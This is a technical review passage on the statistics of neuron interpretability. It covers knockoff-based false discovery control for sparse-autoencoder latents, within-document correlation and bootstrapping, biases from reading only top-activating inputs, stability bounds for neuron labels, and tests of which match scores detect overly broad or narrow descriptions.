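Knockoffs control the false discovery rate without a p-value for each neuron. The analyst generates a synthetic copy of every variable, with the same correlations to the other variables but no information of its own about the label, then trains a model to predict the label from the originals and copies together. An irrelevant variable is as likely to score below its copy in importance as above it, so the number of variables that score below their copies estimates the number of irrelevant ones that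 score above theirs. *DeepPINK* (2018) and *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) used this method to select a network's input variables.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied it to hidden features. From 32,768 sparse-autoencoder latents in Pythia-70M, Enkhbayar took the 512 with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. A regression predicted whether each sentence was positive from the latents and their copies. The statistic $W_j$ is the size of latent $j$'s coefficient minus that of its copy. The cut-off is the smallest $t$ for which

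$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

With $q$ = 0.1, the cut-off was 0.158 and 129 latents passed. At most 11 latents can have lost to their copies by that much, since (11 + 1)/129 is 0.093 and (12 + 1)/129 would exceed 0.1. Because of the added 1 in the numerator, the method yields either no findings or at least 10 at this $q$, so it doesn't suit claims about one or two neurons.

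The guarantee depends on the copies having the right distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, but sparse latents are zero on many inputs. One of the top ten latents was active on only 5% of the sentences, while its copy would have had nonzero values on all of them. The regression may therefore treat a latent and its copy differently even when neither matters. Enkhbayar acknowledges the normal approximation in the abstract but later claims not to assume normality.

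Enkhbayar also concluded that about 75% of the latents carry no sentiment information, which doesn't follow. Knockoffs test whether a latent adds information beyond what the others provide, so two latents that duplicate each other may both fail. Others may fail because there is too little data. The reported 5.4-fold gap in $W$ between selected and rejected latents doesn't validate the method either, because the method selects latents by their $W$.

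A simulation would be more informative. The analyst can keep the real activations, generate artificial labels from 50 known latents, and count how many of the other 462 the procedure selects. If these false selections average more than 10% of all selections over many sets of artificial labels, the normal copies aren't good enough for these data.

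## Checking the data on which a neuron was described

Every score and p-value so far comes from a sample of text or images. If the analyst counts related tokens as independent observations, the standard errors are too small, so irrelevant neurons pass the significance test. Even with correct p-values, a neuron's description can be wrong because the analyst read only the most active inputs, or took them all from one kind of text.

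### Tokens from one document

Tokens from the same document share a topic, a language and an author, so a neuron's activations on them tend to be similar. The intraclass correlation $r$ is the average correlation between its activations on two tokens from the same document. If $n$ tokens come from documents of $m$ tokens each, the mean activation is only as precise as it would be with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

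independent tokens. For one million tokens in 1,000 documents with $r$ = 0.05, the denominator is 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95. That leaves about 19,600 effective tokens, and the true standard errors are √50.95, or 7.1, times larger than they would be for independent tokens.

In the search for French neurons, an analyst who ignored this would report a score of 4 when the correct score is 0.56. If scores are normal and $r$ is 0.05 for every neuron, about 100,000 irrelevant neurons (29%) would pass the cut-off instead of 11.

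Longer documents barely increase the effective number. Doubling them to 2,000 tokens each raises it from 19,600 to 19,800, while spreading the original million tokens over 50,000 documents, with 20 tokens from each, raises it to about 513,000.

$r$ differs between neurons. It may be near 0 for a neuron that responds to commas and 0.5 for one that responds to a topic, and the topic neuron would then have only about 2,000 effective tokens. To find the denominator for a given neuron, the analyst calculates its mean activation in each document, then divides the variance of these means by the variance they would have if tokens were independent. If the overall variance is 1 and each document has 1,000 tokens, the means would have a variance of 0.001 under independence. If their actual variance is 0.051, the denominator is 51.

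The full correction applies when every token in a document has the same label, such as the document's language. If the label varies within documents, the analyst multiplies $r$ by the label's own intraclass correlation, which might be 0.02 for a label such as "contains a digit". The denominator is then 1 + 999 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 2.0, and standard errors are only 1.4 times larger.

For statistics more complicated than a mean, it is easier to bootstrap whole documents instead of single tokens. Each resample then contains 1,000 documents with all their tokens, and the analyst recalculates both the result and any threshold set from the data.

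The difference can be large. Suppose a neuron is active on 40 of the 100 tokens in one document and on none in three other documents of the same length. It is active on 10% of tokens overall. Resampling tokens gives an interval of about 7% to 13%, while resampling documents gives 0% to 30%, because the one document that matters may be missing from a resample or appear in it several times. (Four documents are too few for a reliable interval of either kind.)

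Thresholds set at a quantile are also less accurate when activations from the same document are correlated. The 99.9th percentile of a million activations has 1,000 values above it. If those values were independent, the estimated share of activations above the threshold would have a relative error of about 3%. If they come in equal numbers from 12 documents, the error is closer to 29%. The analyst should therefore report how many documents the values above a threshold come from. If the documents are related, such as chapters of one book or pages of one website, the analyst should resample whole books or websites.

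### What the most active inputs leave out

Resampling documents won't correct a description based on the wrong part of the data. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) read the ten sentences that most activated each neuron they studied in BERT's final layer. They used "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the hidden state at the special token that BERT places at the start of a sentence. They used four datasets: questions from Quora, two collections of text from Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels.

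The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the top sentences described events and began with a date, and in the novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone with only one of these datasets could easily have reported a clear but wrong description.

Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top-activating sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, 27 of 33 random directions in the hidden state, and 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. They found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the datasets. A shared theme among top-activating sentences is poor evidence that a neuron is special, since a random direction usually has one too. This result is less surprising for hidden-state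 coordinates than it would be for MLP neurons, which are more plausibly natural units.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations for the illusion. First, BERT gives similar sentences similar hidden states, so the top sentences in almost any direction tend to come from a cluster with a common theme. Second, the datasets occupy different regions of the hidden-state space, so the cluster changes with the dataset. A linear classifier could tell the four datasets apart with high accuracy, and when they compared a neuron's top ten activations in two datasets, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. Third, the annotators probably imagined some of the patterns, since one found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6. Unusual sentences also recurred, and the most distant 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of all top-ten places, but the illusion persisted without them.

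Some patterns held across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. In any one dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs had such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only about 1.6% had the same trend in all four datasets. This is far more than chance would produce, but about 94% of the trends found in one dataset were absent from at least one of the others.

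The top inputs may also account for little of what a neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each neuron (here a channel) in the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured the impact on each of 50,000 images. A neuron's impact $I(x)$ on image $x$ is the average of its effects on accuracy and on loss, each as a fraction of the model's total. The share of the impact due to the top fraction $\beta$ of images is

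$$TI(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{top }\beta} |I(x)|}{\sum_{\text{all }x} |I(x)|}$$

The table gives averages over all neurons.

| Most active images | Share of all images | Share of the neuron's impact |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77.5% |

Each of the top 15 images has about nine times the average impact, but 15 images are too few to account for much of the total. The top 10% of images account for 12% of the impact in the first layer and 39% in the last group of layers.

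These figures probably overstate how much there is to explain at low activations. The formula adds up absolute changes, so tiny changes in either direction on thousands of images all count, even if they reflect nothing the neuron represents. But some neurons clearly respond to something different at lower activations. Oikarinen and Weng found one that responded to snow and skiing when highly active and to dog-like animals when less active.

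The simplest precaution is to sample from the whole range of activations and weight the results by how many tokens each sample represents. Suppose a neuron is active on 10,000 tokens, and the description fits all of the top 100 and 6 of 20 drawn at random from the other 9,900. The description then fits an estimated (100 + 0.3 × 9,900)/10,000, or 31%, of the tokens that activate the neuron.

### Scoring a description on all inputs

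A full check also needs inputs on which the neuron is inactive, since the concept may be present in those too. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scored descriptions by the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept across all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Paying three people to label every image would cost about $600 for one description of one neuron.

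Labelling a random sample is cheaper but wasteful. If 0.2% of images contain the concept, a random sample of 180 will contain none of them about 70% of the time. The study therefore chose images that were likely to influence the correlation. Let $\bar{a}(x)$ be the neuron's activation on image $x$ and $\bar{c}(x)$ the presence of the concept, both after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The best sampling probability is proportional to $|\bar{a}(x)\,\bar{c}(x)|$. Since $\bar{c}$ is unknown before anyone has labelled the images, the study estimated it with SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image:

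$$q(x) = 0.8\, q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\, p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability under uniform sampling, 1/50,000. Each sampled image gets a weight of $p(x)/q(x)$ to correct for the uneven sampling. An image with 100 times the uniform probability of selection gets a weight of 0.01. The uniform part of $q(x)$ lets images that SigLIP misses still appear, and it keeps any weight from exceeding 5.

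The raters were wrong about 23% of the time. For a rare concept, false positives in a random sample would vastly outnumber true ones, so the study replaced majority votes with the probability that the concept is present given the ratings. Suppose the prior probability is 5%. If all three raters say the concept is present, the odds are

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times \left(\frac{0.77}{0.23}\right)^3 = 1.97$$

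which is a probability of 66%. If two say yes and one says no, the probability is only 15%. A majority vote would treat both cases as certain.

The sampling cut the number of images needed about 13-fold, and the new way of combining ratings cut the number of ratings per image about threefold. Together they reduced the cost to $2.16 per description. The main study covered five description methods and 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, with 180 images per neuron and three raters per image.

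The best method's average correlation was only about 0.2, so a typical description accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in activation. Descriptions could achieve more than this, because rating errors lower the correlation and the study allowed only one concept per description. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, also tested longer descriptions of ResNet-50 neurons with an automatic score. One method's correlation rose from 0.18 with one concept to 0.29 with an average of 4.4 concepts.

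The best-performing method was a one-concept version of the linear explanations that Oikarinen and Weng proposed in 2024, which fit the whole range of activations. Two methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones. *Beyond Top Activations* suggests that the language models' descriptions were too specific because these methods focused on highly activating images, and that the quality of their descriptions varied more between neurons.

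SigLIP both helped to produce the winning descriptions and supplied the prior probabilities for combining the ratings, which weakens the ranking. The earlier version also reported results with a uniform prior. Linear explanations still came first, but in one model their lead over the runner-up shrank from 0.052 to 0.028, with standard errors of nearly 0.02 on each score. The earlier version also estimated the raters' error rate at 13%, using five neurons with unambiguous concepts. Analysts using this method should measure the error rate on concepts as difficult as those they are studying. Analysts without a model like SigLIP can sample in proportion to the squared activation, which is less efficient but still much better than uniform sampling.

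### Whether another sample would give the same description

The description may still depend on which images or texts happened to be in the probing dataset. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, approach this problem by treating description as the inverse of machine learning. Training starts with a human concept and searches for a network that matches it. Describing a neuron starts with part of a network and searches for a matching concept:

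$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c\,\in\,C}\; \widehat{\text{sim}}(f, c; D)$$

Here $f$ is the neuron, $C$ is the list of candidate concepts, and $\widehat{\text{sim}}$ is the similarity between the neuron and a concept on the probing dataset $D$, measured with any of several scores. The comparison is useful because both searches can overfit. A network may fit its training data by luck, and a concept may score highest because of accidents in $D$.

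Their bound limits this error for all the candidates at once. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\max_{c\,\in\,C}\; \big|\widehat{\text{sim}}(f,c;D) - \text{sim}(f,c)\big| \;\le\; \varepsilon\!\left(\frac{\delta}{|C|}\right)$$

where $\text{sim}$ is the similarity over the whole population that $D$ came from, $|C|$ is the number of candidates, and $\varepsilon$ is the margin of error for one concept at the stated error probability. Dividing $\delta$ by $|C|$ is a Bonferroni correction over concepts. It follows that the winner's true similarity is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best candidate's, since at worst $D$ overrates the winner by $\varepsilon$ and underrates the best by the same amount.

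For most of the scores they analyse,

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of inputs that count towards the score. Accuracy uses all of them. Intersection over union uses those where the neuron is active or the concept is present, precision those where the neuron is active, and recall those where the concept is present. For AUROC, $N$ is the size of the dataset times $\rho(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the concept's frequency.

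The next table applies the formula to 10,000 inputs, 1,000 candidates and $\delta$ = 0.05. It uses the two cases that Yan and colleagues simulated: a common concept present in 5% of inputs and a rare one present in 0.1%. The neuron is active on 5% of inputs in both cases.

| Score | Inputs that count, common concept | Margin of error | Inputs that count, rare concept | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
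| Accuracy | 10,000 | 0.02 | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| Intersection over union | 700 | 0.09 | 501 | 0.10 |
| Precision | 500 | 0.10 | 500 | 0.10 |
| Recall | 500 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.73 |
| AUROC | 475 | 0.11 | 10 | 0.73 |

A margin of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 is too wide to be useful. In the simulations, as in the formula, recall and AUROC were much less reliable for the rare concept, though AUROC did better than the formula suggests for the common one. The simulations also confirmed that the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the dataset's size, so halving the error takes four times as much data. The number of candidates matters much less. Raising it from 1,000 to 20,000 increases the margin for accuracy only from 0.023 to 0.026.

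As Yan and colleagues state, the bound requires a finite list of candidates, a score between 0 and 1, and independent inputs from one population. Tokens from the same document are not independent. For accuracy on a million tokens, the bound gives a margin of 0.002. If the tokens come from 1,000 independent documents of equal length, the analyst can treat each document's accuracy as one observation, which raises the margin to 0.07.

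### The bootstrap and its guarantee

The bound doesn't tell the analyst which other concepts might have won. For that, Yan and colleagues propose a procedure called Bootstrap Explanation, which works with any method that picks concepts from a list:

1. Draw $K$ new datasets from the probing dataset with replacement, each the same size as the original.
2. Run the method on each new dataset and record the winning concept.
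3. Sort the concepts by how often they won.
4. Add concepts to a set $S$, starting with the most frequent, until they account for at least $t$ of the $K$ wins.

Suppose that with $K$ = 100 and $t$ = 95, "dog" wins 60 times, "wolf" 25, "fox" 12 and "cat" 3. The running totals are 60, 85 and 97, so the set is "dog", "wolf" and "fox".

They also give a lower limit on the probability that $S$ contains the right concept, $c^*$. It requires $c^*$ to be on the list and its true similarity to exceed every other candidate's by at least $\Delta$. A run can then go wrong only if some similarity is off by at least $\Delta/2$. Setting the margin of error equal to $\Delta/2$ gives the probability $p$ of a wrong run, which for accuracy is

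$$p = 2|C|\,e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset. This is very sensitive to $\Delta$. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 inputs, $p$ is 0.7% for a gap of 0.05 and 67% for a gap of 0.04. For a gap of 0.03 the formula exceeds 1, so there is no guarantee. Near-synonyms such as "dog" and "puppy" will often be closer than that. So will two unrelated concepts that a polysemantic neuron responds to equally. The analyst also never observes $\Delta$, only the gap on the probing dataset, which can be too large by up to $2\varepsilon$.

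The theorem itself contains an error. If $k$ is the number of runs won by concepts in $S$, the published limit is the probability of fewer than $K-k$ wrong runs. When all 100 runs agree, this is the probability of fewer than zero wrong runs, so the most stable result possible gets a guarantee of 0%. The last line of the proof has a different sum, which is no better. The correct limit is easy to derive. If $c^*$ is outside $S$, all $k$ runs won by concepts in $S$ were wrong, so $S$ must contain $c^*$ whenever fewer than $k$ runs are wrong:

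$$P(c^* \in S) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{K}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{K-i}$$

In the dog example, with $p$ = 0.05, the published formula gives 12% and this one nearly 100%.

100% is too optimistic, because both formulas treat the runs as independent. All the runs resample one dataset, so if that dataset is misleading, they can all be wrong. If every wolf in the images stands in snow, "snow" may be the top answer in all 100 runs for a neuron that responds to wolves, and adding more runs can't fix this. The set $S$ still usefully describes how much the answer varies under resampling, but the analyst shouldn't attach a coverage probability to it.

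Yan and colleagues applied the procedure with 100 runs to Network Dissection and to CLIP-Dissect, which names neurons using a model trained on images and captions. The table gives the average share of runs won by the top concept and the average number of concepts needed to cover 90% of runs.

| Image classifier | CLIP-Dissect, top concept | CLIP-Dissect, concepts needed | Network Dissection, top concept | Network Dissection, concepts needed |
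|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 3.1 | 79.2% | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 5.9 | 91.3% | 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 5.6 | 27.8% | 7.0 |

Even mild resampling often changed a neuron's label, so a label reported without the share of runs that produced it can seem more certain than it is. In one test with CLIP-Dissect, 100 resampling runs added only about 30% to the computing time, because the activations don't have to be recalculated.

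A stable name may still be a bad one. Network Dissection was most stable on ViT-B/16, but in the automatic scoring in *Beyond Top Activations*, its descriptions of neurons in that model had an average correlation of only 0.03 with the activations. The two studies measured activations differently, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the list of candidate concepts lacks the right one, the same poor substitute can be chosen every time, which could easily produce this result. The guarantee is based on the assumption that the list contains the right concept, and the bound shows only that the chosen candidate is nearly as good as the best one on the list.

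The guarantee also doesn't extend to a different population. Resampling the Quora questions would probably have kept confirming that neuron 221 responds to questions about songs. Only a second dataset from another source can reveal this kind of error, and the analyst then has to separate the effect of the source from ordinary sampling noise. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) does this by splitting each of two evaluation sets in half 2,000 times and comparing how often halves of the same set and halves of different sets disagree about the best description of a feature. If halves of the same set disagree for 20% of neurons and halves of different sets for 22%, the source hardly matters, but if halves of different sets disagree for 60%, many of the descriptions apply only to the dataset that produced them.

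## Checking the score that matches a neuron to a concept

A description can score well on a second dataset and still be wrong, because some match scores barely change when the description gets worse. With such a score, an analyst can't tell a good description from one that is far too broad or too narrow. The analyst should damage the labels and check that the score falls.

### What each score measures

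Suppose a neuron's activation is either 1 (active) or 0 (inactive). The neuron is active on $A$ inputs, $C$ inputs are labeled as containing the concept, and $S$ inputs meet both conditions. Precision, $P = S/A$, is the share of inputs activating the neuron that are labeled with the concept. Recall, $R = S/C$, is the share of inputs labeled with the concept that activate the neuron.

Yan and colleagues use the two names this way. Oikarinen and colleagues swap them in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* because they treat the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity rather than treating the neuron as a detector of the concept. AUROC and AUPRC also have two versions, depending on whether the activations are used to predict the labels or the labels are used to predict the neuron's activity.

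| Score | Definition | Approximate value when neuron and concept are rare |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | $2S/(A+C)$ | $2PR/(P+R)$ |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | $S/(A+C-S)$ | $PR/(P+R-PR)$ |
| Correlation | How closely activations and labels rise and fall together | $\sqrt{PR}$ |
| AUPRC | Average precision down a ranking of the inputs | $PR$ |
| AUROC, activations predict labels | Probability that an input with the concept outranks one without it | $(1+R)/2$ |
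| AUROC, labels predict activity | Probability that an active input outranks an inactive one | $(1+P)/2$ |
| Mean activation difference | Mean activation with the concept minus mean activation without it | $R$ |
| Accuracy | Share of inputs where neuron and label agree | 1 |

F1, IoU, correlation and AUPRC fall when either precision or recall falls. For a rare concept, AUROC and the mean activation difference depend on only one of the two, and accuracy depends on neither. F1 equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so F1 and IoU always rank descriptions in the same order.

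Accuracy had the smallest sampling error in the simulations of Yan and colleagues, but it can still be uninformative. In their rare-concept case, the true accuracy is 0.951, almost the same as the 0.950 that a concept would score if it never occurred.

### Damaging the labels by hand

Suppose a neuron is active on 100 of 100,000 inputs, the concept is present in 100, and 80 inputs have both. If the analyst removes half the concept labels at random, 50 remain, about 40 of them on active inputs. This imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. If the analyst instead adds 100 labels to random inputs, almost none land on active ones. This imitates a description that is too broad, such as "animal" for a neuron that responds to dogs.

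| Score | Original labels | Half removed | 100 wrong ones added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| IoU | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Correlation | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| AUPRC, either version | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| AUROC, activations predict labels | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| AUROC, labels predict activity | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
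| Mean activation difference | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy | 0.9996 | 0.9993 | 0.9986 |

The first version of AUROC doesn't detect the removed labels because it compares a typical labelled input with a typical unlabelled one. Removing the labels adds 50 inputs to the 99,900 unlabelled ones, which hardly changes that group. The remaining labelled inputs are a random half of the originals, so they are similar to the full set.

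This problem disappears for common concepts. If an on–off neuron matches a concept perfectly and the concept is present in a share $\gamma$ of inputs, removing half the labels lowers this AUROC by

$$\frac{\gamma}{2(2-\gamma)}$$

which is 0.17 for a concept in half of all inputs, 0.0025 for one in 1%, and 0.00025 for one in 0.1%.

### Eighteen scores under two tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two kinds of damage into tests. The missing labels test removes each positive label with a probability of one half, and the extra labels test adds as many random positive labels as there already are. They had found that 19 earlier studies differed in the score, the source of the labels, the probing dataset, and whether they scored whole inputs, tokens or pixels. The tests examine only the score. Most of the studies used one or two scores without justifying the choice.

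The researchers scaled every score to run from 0 to 1 and counted how often the damage lowered it by more than 0.001. To pass, a score had to fall by that much for over 90% of neurons in both tests, both on real neurons and on ideal neurons that matched a concept perfectly. The concepts for the ideal neurons ranged from one present in half of all inputs to one present in 1 of every 10,000. The real neurons came from eight settings in image classifiers and GPT-2 models. Most were output neurons or trained concept detectors, whose correct concept is known. For hidden neurons, the researchers treated the concept with the highest IoU as correct, which slightly favours IoU.

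The table gives the percentage of real neurons for which each score fell. The last column comes from a separate experiment on neurons with known concepts. It shows how well each score ranked correct neuron-concept pairs above incorrect ones. A value of 1 means perfect ranking.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7 | 0.0 | 0.67 |
| Recall | 45.7 | 99.8 | 0.80 |
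| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 | 0.81 |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | 0.72 |
| Balanced accuracy, activations predict labels | 64.2 | 99.5 | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy, labels predict activity | 98.7 | 53.7 | 0.80 |
| AUROC, activations predict labels | 52.8 | 100.0 | 0.76 |
| AUROC, labels predict activity | 95.0 | 59.2 | 0.77 |
| AUPRC, activations predict labels | 99.2 | 95.6 | 0.69 |
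| AUPRC, labels predict activity | 95.6 | 99.5 | 0.84 |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | 0.88 |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 87.8 | 60.3 | 0.66 |
| Rank correlation | 64.1 | 49.2 | 0.09 |
| Rank correlation, top-and-random inputs | 80.0 | 59.8 | 0.34 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 99.3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted pointwise mutual information | 95.9 | 58.8 | 0.80 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8 | 99.3 | 0.70 |

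F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, and the AUPRC in which labels predict activity all passed. The other AUPRC, also called average precision, failed only on ideal neurons whose concept was in half of all inputs, where doubling the labels puts a label on nearly every input. Weighted pointwise mutual information passed only in some settings.

Precision can't pass the extra labels test because adding labels never lowers it. The most common human evaluation has this flaw because it measures only precision. Raters look at the most active inputs and judge whether the description fits. This method is popular partly because nobody has to label the inactive inputs.

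In one version of "top-and-random", a shortcut from studies of language models, half of the 50 inputs came from the 0.2% that activated the neuron most and half came from the whole dataset. In the worked example, such a sample has less than a 5% chance of containing any of the 100 wrong labels, so those labels usually don't change the correlation at all. This explains why Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that neuron descriptions with very high top-and-random correlations had low F1 scores. Analysts can still oversample active inputs if they use the sampling weights from the previous section.

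Randomly changing labels only approximates a bad description. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an image classifier, using real broader and narrower categories from the WordNet hierarchy, and called the results essentially identical. No score crossed the 90% threshold in either direction, but some changed a lot. For example, balanced accuracy with labels as predictors fell for none of the neurons when the extra labels were random, but for 65% when they came from real broader categories.

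### Scores that pass can still mislead

Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passed both, but it depends on a neuron's average activation, which the next layer's biases can offset. In the paper's table, adding 1 to every activation in a bird classifier lowered cosine similarity's score for known concepts from 0.90 to 0.04 and changed no other score.

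F1 and IoU also have a weakness that the averages don't show. Among the output neurons of a scene classifier, both scores fell for only 57% of neurons in the missing labels test, compared with 99% for correlation. An overly strict detection threshold could cause this. If a concept is in 1,000 inputs and the neuron counts as active only on 10 of them, IoU is 10/1,000 = 0.0100. Removing half the labels barely lowers it, to about 5/505 = 0.0099. An analyst who uses IoU should check that the neuron is active about as often as the concept is present, or use correlation, which needs no threshold.

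Correlation is the best default on this evidence. The evidence is strongest for output neurons, and hidden neurons may differ.

### SIEVE and generated images

Instead of labelling existing images, an analyst can generate new ones that show the concept. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* does this in a method called SIEVE, which is designed to drop neurons without a clear function and reject inaccurate concepts. It describes neurons in the second-to-last layer of image classifiers in three steps:

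1. **Select.** Divide the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations by the median, and drop the neuron if the ratio is below 10.
2. **Hypothesize.** Take the 20 most active images, crop each to its most active region and group similar crops. For each group, choose the two best-fitting concepts from a list with CLIP, a model that matches images to text.
3. **Verify.** Generate images of each concept and calculate the activation rate, the share of them that activate the neuron above its 99th percentile on the original dataset.

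For one neuron in ResNet-18, "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" only 0.26, although both concepts came from the neuron's most active images. SIEVE discards every concept below the average rate, then recalculates the average for the rest.

On ResNet-50, with a list of 3,000 common words, SIEVE's mean activation rate was 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect and 50.2% for a method called WWW. Without the verification step, SIEVE's rate was 72.9%. Part of the gain from that step comes from removing low-scoring concepts, which raises the average without improving any description. For example, if five concepts have rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, and dropping the two below average raises it to 0.8. A fairer comparison would apply the same filter to every method, report the share of concepts it keeps, and score the remaining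 concepts on new images.

SIEVE's advantage over CLIP-Dissect was much smaller on output neurons, where the correct label is known. With the same word list, the average similarity between description and label on ResNet-50 was 0.791 for SIEVE and 0.787 for CLIP-Dissect. On the image transformer ViT-B/16, the averages were 0.786 for SIEVE and 0.754 for CLIP-Dissect.

The activation rate is also a form of recall, so it can't detect a description that is too narrow. The description "curly dense coat" would score 0.98 even if the neuron responded to every dog. This is a particular problem for SIEVE, because the paper presents its finer-grained descriptions as an advantage. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining recall on generated images with precision on real ones. A recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.3 give an F1 of only 0.44.

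Generated images cause a related problem for other scores. If the analyst compares them with ordinary images and labels all the ordinary ones as lacking the concept, some of those labels will be wrong. Studies that do this tend to use AUROC or the mean activation difference. These scores change little when labels are missing, which is also why they fail the missing labels test.

The selection step can discard good neurons too. A typical ImageNet category covers 0.1% of the images, so a neuron that responds to just one category may have an ordinary 99th-percentile activation. The ratio of the 99th percentile to the median also depends on the zero point. If the 99th percentile is 5 and the median is 0.5, the ratio is 10, but adding 1 to every activation reduces it to 4. Removing the selection step lowered the mean activation rate to 77.9%, but changing the cut-off from 4 to 12 made almost no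 difference.

Verification is weaker when the generator can't imitate the model's usual inputs. SIEVE's mean activation rate fell from 84.4% for a classifier trained on ordinary scenes to 75.5% for one trained on satellite images, and CLIP-Dissect's fell from 56.9% to 43.2%.

### When the labels are wrong

Scores that pass the label tests fall when labels are wrong, whether the error comes from the description or the rater. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the 100 inputs, out of 100,000, that contain a concept, and a rater makes mistakes on 1% of inputs. The rater correctly marks 99 of the 100 and wrongly marks about 999 others. Precision is still 0.99, but recall and IoU fall to 0.09 and correlation to 0.30. At the 13% error rate that Oikarinen and colleagues first measured among crowd workers, a perfect description would have a correlation of 0.07.

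If the analyst knows the rater's false-positive rate $f$ and miss rate $m$, the true share of inputs with the concept is

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share} - f}{1 - f - m}$$

The analyst applies this formula to active and inactive inputs separately, assuming that the error rates are the same in both groups. It works poorly for rare concepts because it needs a very precise estimate of the false positive rate $f$. If the analyst puts $f$ at 0.9% when it is really 1%, the formula estimates that about 100 inactive inputs have the concept when none do, which halves the estimated recall. Even with 10,000 inputs known to lack the concept, the estimate of $f$ would have a standard error of 0.1 percentage points.

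Having a second rater check the positives is more practical. In the example, the second rater checks 1,098 inputs and keeps about 98 true labels and 10 false ones, which raises IoU from 0.09 to 0.89. This works only if the two raters make their mistakes independently, and both may well mislabel the same ambiguous inputs.

A neuron with a low false-positive rate can also be wrong in most of its detections if the concept is rare. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler studied a scene classifier's neuron labelled "buffet". Its activation exceeded 20% of its maximum on 12.4% of images without a buffet, and they concluded that a detection at this threshold is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. That would be true only if buffets were common. If 1% of 10,000 images show a buffet and the neuron detects all 100, it also responds to about 1,228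 of the other 9,900, so 92% of its detections are wrong.

In their follow-up, they used a second dataset, ADE20K, and paid crowd workers to add missing annotations to 1,050 images because the existing ones were so incomplete. With those additions, the buffet neuron's false-positive rate was 25.8%, twice the supposed limit.

### Labels written by language models

Language models make labelling inexpensive, but their errors aren't random. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) examined 104 apparent false positives from an automatic labeller of biomedical text. Eighteen were correct labels missing from the dataset. In 59 of the 86 real errors, the labeller treated partial evidence as support for a broader claim. Errors of this kind add labels to related inputs, which are also more likely to activate a neuron.

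Such errors can raise a score as well as lower it. Suppose a neuron responds to the word "court", and the labeller marks every text containing that word as legal, including reports on tennis. The description "legal text" then scores well because the neuron responds to the same tennis reports that the labeller wrongly marks as legal. To catch this, people should check a sample of labels on inputs that activate the neuron and another on inputs that don't.

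Overall agreement with human annotators is a less useful check, and it depends on which cases are included. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), most human annotators agreed with the automatic labels of model responses on 417 of 570 items (73%). Merging the labels into two classes and excluding unclear cases raised agreement to 426 of 515 (83%). Counting the 55 excluded items as disagreements lowers that figure to 75%.

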